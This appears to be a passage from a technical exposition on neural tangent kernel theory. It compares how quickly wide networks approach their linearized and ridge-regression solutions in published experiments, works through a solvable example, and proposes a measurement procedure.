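For 100 training points and β = 0.5, the constants in the 2026 proof require about 10¹⁵ hidden units to bring the bound on the linearization gap down to 1. But experiments suggest that networks with a few thousand units per layer can follow their linearized models closely. The strongest of these results come from training on clean labels without a penalty. The 2026 paper was the first to compare penalized networks directly with their own ridge solutions, and those comparisons show the direction of the trend more clearly than its rate.

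### Networks without a penalty

Lee and colleagues trained several kinds of network and compared their outputs and losses during training with those of the linearized models. The table lists four of the tests. They calculated the linearized model's path from its formula in the first test and trained the linearized model directly in the other three.

| Network | Training images | Loss and updates |
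|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ReLU, 5 hidden layers of 2,048 units | 256 from CIFAR, two classes | Squared error, full training set |
| Convolutional, tanh, 3 hidden layers of 512 channels | 128 from CIFAR, two classes | Squared error, full training set, momentum |
| Fully connected, ReLU, 2 hidden layers of 2,048 units | 50,000 handwritten digits | Cross-entropy, batches of 64, momentum |
| Wide residual network, 1,024 channels | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | Squared error, batches of 8, momentum |

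The two models behaved similarly in all four tests. The last test is the most striking because a residual network trained on a full image collection in small batches is far from the theorem's setting. Direct training also avoids storing or inverting a kernel matrix, which would have 500,000 rows for 50,000 images and ten outputs.

How closely a trained network matches its linearized model depends on width, depth and the amount of data. In further tests with squared error, Lee and colleagues varied the depth of fully connected networks from 1 to 16 and that of convolutional networks from 1 to 32, using 128 training images. For fully connected networks, they also varied the number of images from 32 to 4,096. The final gap between the two models' outputs generally fell with width and grew with the number of images, so a larger dataset needs a wider network to keep the gap the same.

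Cross-entropy makes it harder to compare a network with its linearized model late in training. Squared error pulls the outputs toward fixed targets, but cross-entropy can keep increasing them indefinitely. If the outputs of a narrow network and its linearized model already differ when this growth begins, the gap can become large. Wider networks began to separate from their linearized models later.

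Lee and colleagues tested whether the theory predicts the variation between random starts by training 100 tanh networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on 128 points. The mean and variance of the networks' outputs followed the infinite-width formulas throughout training. None of these experiments added noise to the labels or a penalty to the loss, so they support only the unpenalized theorem.

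### Why the kernel changes more slowly than the bound

The same paper contains the kernel drift measurement mentioned earlier, in which the empirical kernel changed by roughly 1/n although the proof guarantees only 1/√n. The ReLU networks in that test trained for 131,072 steps. Lee and colleagues also found that the distance each layer's weights moved, relative to their starting size, fell as 1/√n for the input and output layers and as 1/n for the layers between them.

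The difference between the layers comes from the number of weights. In the NTK parametrization, a matrix between two hidden layers has n² entries whose typical size does not depend on the width n, so its norm grows as n. The input and output matrices have on the order of n entries, so their norms grow as √n. If each layer moves a distance that does not depend on width, dividing that distance by these norms gives exactly the measured ratios. The measurement therefore agrees with Liu and colleagues' result that the total distance does not shrink with width.

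The one-hidden-layer network from the beginning shows why the kernel can drift more slowly than the bound. Its output is (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢφ(uᵢx), and each weight moves by about 1/√n during training. The change in uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ, while the change in vᵢ has no factor of vᵢ. To first order, each unit's contribution to the change in the kernel therefore contains an odd power of vᵢ. Since the initial vᵢ are equally likely to be positive or negative, these contributions mostly cancel.

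To first order, the change in the kernel is a sum of n terms of size 1/√n, divided by n. If the terms all had the same sign, the change would be of order 1/√n. With random signs they partly cancel, and the change is of order 1/n. Second-order changes do not cancel, but they are also of order 1/n. The proof has to cover every direction in which the weights might move, including those in which all units change the kernel the same way, but gradient descent from a random start does not move in those directions.

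This argument assumes a smooth activation. In a ReLU network, about √n units lie close enough to their threshold to switch on or off for a given input. If their effects on the kernel have random signs, they add up to order n^(1/4), and the kernel changes by about n^(−3/4). This exponent is halfway between the −1/2 of the bound and the −1 of the smooth case. Lee and colleagues report only that the measured change was closer to 1/n, so the exact exponent for ReLU networks remains open.

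No comparable cancellation occurs at the start of training. Lee and colleagues computed kernels for random inputs with 1,024 coordinates, using networks with one and three hidden layers. The distance between the empirical and analytic kernels fell as 1/√n, as the central limit theorem predicts. Averaging the kernels from several random initializations reduced the distance further.

### Weight movement with wrong labels

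In their 2019 experiments with corrupted class labels, Hu and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved from θ₀. The final distance increased with the number of training examples and the noise level, and decreased as the penalty grew. It did not depend on width once the network was wide enough, or on the learning rate once that was small enough. They reported the direction of these effects but did not fit rates.

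The distance depends on the number of examples because, in the linearized model without a penalty, the weights move to the nearest point that fits all targets. Each new example adds a condition that this point must meet, so the distance can only grow or stay the same.

Noise in class labels needs a separate calculation, because a flipped label weakens the signal as well as adding an error. Suppose that the true labels y* are +1 or −1, each flips with probability q, and the network starts at zero output. The expected squared distance needed to fit the observed labels is

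A + 4q(1 − q)(B − A),

where A = y*ᵀΘ̂⁻¹y* is the squared distance for the true labels and B = Σᵢ 1/sᵢ is the average squared distance for completely random ones. For q below ½, more noise moves the weights farther exactly when random labels are harder to fit than the true ones.

In the earlier two-input example, with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, fitting the true labels requires a squared distance of 1.05 if both are +1. If each label flips with probability 0.2, the expected squared distance rises to 7.1, because fitting labels of opposite sign requires a squared distance of 20. A distance penalty with β = 0.1 cuts the expected squared distance to 2.2. The linearized model thus predicts the reported effects of noise and of the penalty when the classes are easier to learn than random labels.

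In the earlier test on airplanes and automobiles, Hu and colleagues plotted how far the fourth layer's weights moved, and both of their methods reduced this movement. They based their view that this network and the one for handwritten digits behaved almost linearly on such small movements. This evidence is indirect because the kernel can change even when the weights move little relative to their starting size, as in Liu and colleagues' counterexample, which has a nonlinearity after the output. A direct test would have compared the networks' outputs with those of their linearized models.

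As noted earlier, they doubted that their 34-layer residual network behaved almost linearly. The wide residual network of Lee and colleagues shows that skip connections alone do not prevent linear behavior. The two experiments differed in width, loss, labels and regularization, so comparing them does not show which of these differences matters most.

### A network that beat its kernel

Tianyang Hu and colleagues (2021) compared networks with kernel regression on data with Gaussian noise. They drew 100 training inputs from a square in the plane and used two target functions, one that is zero everywhere and one that is the squared distance from the origin. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5, and they repeated each test 100 times. The networks had two hidden ReLU layers of 500 units.

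For both targets, the network with weight decay had the lowest error, below that of kernel regression with a ridge penalty. Without penalties, both methods recovered the targets poorly. The result supports using penalties with noisy data. It also shows that the penalized network and the kernel regression were different estimators, because by the triangle inequality two predictors are at least as far apart as the difference between their distances from the target f*.

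The experiment had several features that could separate them:

- Tianyang Hu and colleagues trained the network with RMSProp, which rescales the update of each weight by the recent size of its gradients. Their theorem covers ordinary gradient descent.
- They chose the two penalties separately with a noise-free validation set, from 0.01 to 1 for the kernel and from 0.1 to 10 for the network.
- The network had two trained hidden layers, whereas the kernel in their theory belongs to a network with one.
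- The inputs filled a square, whereas the theory puts them on a sphere.

The last point may matter for the second target. If the experiment used the kernel from the theory, the kernel predictions grow in proportion to the distance from the origin along any ray. The target grows with the square of that distance, so the kernel could not match it with any amount of data. In that case, the network's advantage may have had little to do with its width.

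On the digits 5 and 8 with noisy labels, the penalized network and penalized kernel both had lower and more stable error rates than the unpenalized methods at higher noise levels. The selected penalties again rose with the noise. At σ = 1, cross-validation chose a network penalty of 200. The kernel's candidate penalties ranged from 1 to 100, and its matrix was divided by 784, the number of pixels. Similar error rates under such different settings do not show that the network and kernel made similar predictions.

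### Penalized networks and their ridge solutions

In 2026, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues directly compared networks trained with the distance penalty to kernel ridge regression. They used the NTK parametrization and subtracted each network's output at initialization, as in their shifted network with m = 0. Their main tests used gradient descent on the full training set.

Their synthetic task had inputs drawn uniformly between −6 and 6 and targets

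y = sin x + cos 2x + ε,

with Gaussian noise ε. It had a few hundred training points, and they varied the number of input dimensions. They also used three standard regression datasets: Airline, which concerns flight delays; Taxi, which concerns trip durations; and UCI Year, in which the task is to predict the release year of a song from its sound.

For each width they measured two gaps after training:

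- The weight gap was the Euclidean distance between the network's final weights and those of the linearized model's ridge solution.
- The output gap was the largest difference between the two models' predictions on a validation set one fifth the size of the training set.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues repeated the tests with five random seeds and plotted the mean and standard error. Both gaps fell as the width increased, on the synthetic task and on all three standard datasets. The main synthetic plots used β = 0.5, and further tests with β = 0.1 showed the same trend for networks with one and three hidden layers. The researchers also ran the comparison for several other penalty strengths and with stochastic gradient descent at several batch sizes.

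These are the most relevant measurements for noisy targets, because they compare a penalized network with the solution the theorem predicts for it. They support convergence, but Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues report no fitted slope. A gap that falls with width is consistent with both the proved rate of about 1/√n and a faster rate such as 1/n.

The tests also could not cover larger widths, depths or datasets, because computing and inverting the kernel matrix took too many computing resources, although training the networks themselves took far fewer. UCI Year has about 515,000 songs, and a kernel matrix for all of them would take about 2 terabytes in double precision, while the graphics card used in the tests has 48 gigabytes of memory. Training the linearized model directly, as Lee and colleagues had done in 2019, would have removed the need for the matrix.

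In the tests with small batches, part of the measured gap may come from the penalty, which leaves some error on each training example. At a fixed learning rate, the updates from different batches then keep moving the weights around the minimum, in both the network and the linearized model, and greater width does not remove this movement. Without a penalty, the error on every example can go to zero, so the updates shrink to zero too.

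### The rates in an example that can be solved

A small example with the distance penalty shows what slopes to expect. The network has one hidden layer with φ(z) = z, so its output at x = 1 is u·v/√n, and it is trained on a single target of 1. The initial weights satisfy ‖u‖² = ‖v‖² = n and u·v = 0, so the initial output is zero and the kernel is 2. The linearized model's output therefore ends at 2/(2 + β).

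Write e for the error that remains at the network's minimum. Setting the gradient of the penalized loss to zero shows that training multiplies u + v by 1/(1 − ρ) and u − v by 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ = e/(β√n). Putting these back into the output gives

1 − e = (2e/β) / (1 − ρ²)².

As n grows, ρ goes to zero and this becomes the equation for the ridge solution. At finite width, the leading terms are

weight gap ≈ √2 / ((2 + β)²√n),

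output gap ≈ 4β / ((2 + β)⁴n).

The table gives the values for β = 0.5. The last column shows a typical difference between ridge predictions made with the empirical kernel and those made with the analytic kernel, if the starting weights are Gaussian instead of having exactly the norms above.

| Width n | Weight gap | Output gap | Change in the kernel | Effect of the random kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
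| 100 | 0.023 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 1,600 | 0.006 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 | 0.004 |
| 25,600 | 0.0014 | 0.000002 | 0.00004 | 0.001 |

The weight gap falls at the proved rate, while the output gap falls as 1/n. The same difference appears for other smooth activations with one hidden layer. The Jacobian changes by order 1/√n, and this change moves the weights of the two models apart. The norm of the change sums squares, so contributions from different units cannot cancel. The effect on the output is smaller because the units' contributions to it have random signs and partly cancel.

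For this example, the paper's constants allow an output gap of about 25 at width 100, ignoring the logarithmic factor. The actual gap is about 50,000 times smaller. Much of that difference comes from the cancellation, and the rest from the loose estimates in the proof.

The example also shows that the weight and output gaps need to be measured separately, because they can move in opposite directions. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the weight gap by about 40% but cuts the output gap by more than half, because both models then fit the target more closely. Larger starting errors increase both gaps, and doubling the target multiplies the weight gap by four and the output gap by eight. Noise that enlarges the starting errors should therefore make the linearization less accurate at a given width.

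The next table compares these rates with the proofs and the experiments. The proved rates for the two gaps omit the logarithmic factor.

| Quantity | Proved rate | Measured rate | Rate for one smooth hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel change without a penalty | 1/√n | Close to 1/n, Lee and colleagues | 1/n |
| Empirical minus analytic kernel at the start | 1/√n | 1/√n, Lee and colleagues | 1/√n |
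| Weight gap with a distance penalty | 1/√n | Falls, no fitted rate, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues | 1/√n |
| Output gap with a distance penalty | 1/√n | Falls, no fitted rate, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues | 1/n |

If deep networks follow the same pattern, the randomness of the starting kernel is the main obstacle to matching the analytic ridge solution. In the example, its effect is about 30 times that of linearization at width 100 and about 500 times at width 25,600.

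### What the Kin8nm results measure

The Kin8nm errors quoted earlier come from Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, who compared six methods. Kin8nm has 8,192 examples from a simulated robot arm, and the task is to predict how far the end of the arm is from a target.

| Method | Root-mean-square test error |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, exact | Ran out of memory |
| The same, approximated with 200 inducing points | 0.075 |
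| One penalized wide network with zero prior mean | 0.099 |
| Ensemble of five wide networks | 0.104 |
| One shallow network | 0.201 |
| One wide network without a penalty | 0.788 |

Inducing points are a small set of inputs that stand in for the full dataset. The Gaussian process that used them had the lowest error, so a standard kernel suited this task better than the tangent kernel did. The table has no error bars, so the 0.005 difference between the penalized network and the ensemble is hard to interpret.

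These figures measure accuracy, not closeness to the ridge solution. Two predictors with an error of 0.099 each could differ by up to 0.198. To show closeness, the table would need to include the error of kernel ridge regression with the network's own empirical kernel, and preferably the distance between the two sets of predictions. This should have been feasible, since a kernel matrix for 8,192 points takes only about half a gigabyte in double precision. The exact Gaussian process probably ran out of memory because of how the software carried out the calculation.

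The unpenalized network's error is also too large to show what fitting noise does. The targets have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so always predicting their average would give an error of about that size. The network's error is three times as large, which suggests that something else went wrong, such as unstable or incomplete training, or a large contribution from the random starting function.

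### How to measure the gap

A measurement of the linearization gap should hold everything fixed except the width. For a network with a distance penalty, the following procedure separates the gap from the other sources of error:

1. Fix the data, the penalty β and a held-out set of inputs. For each width, draw θ₀ from a recorded seed and keep a copy. Use the NTK parametrization, so that β means the same thing at every width.
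2. Compute the empirical kernel at θ₀ and solve (Θ̂ + βI)a = y − f(X, θ₀). The linearized model's final weights are θ₀ + Jᵀa. If the matrix is too large, train the linearized model directly on the same penalized loss.
3. Train the network from the same θ₀ on the full training set until the norm of the penalized gradient falls below a fixed tolerance.
4. Record the Euclidean distance between the two final weight vectors. Dividing it by the norm of θ₀ would make it fall faster with width than the gap itself does.
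5. Record the largest and the root-mean-square difference between the outputs, on the training inputs and on the held-out inputs.
6. Repeat with several seeds at each width, and fit a line to the logarithm of each gap against the logarithm of the width.

The tolerance in step 3 has to be strict. In a wide enough network, stopping at a gradient norm of τ can leave the weights up to 2τ/β from the minimum. With β = 0.5 and τ = 0.001, that distance is 0.004, almost as large as the weight gap at width 1,600 in the solved example. The measured curve would then level off at larger widths even if the true gap kept falling. The output gap is even smaller, so measuring it requires a stricter tolerance and usually double precision.

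A moderate range of widths is enough to tell the two candidate rates apart. If the largest width is 16 times the smallest and the mean gap at each end has a standard error of 20%, the log-log slope between them has a standard error of about 0.1. The candidate slopes, −½ and −1, differ by about five times that error.
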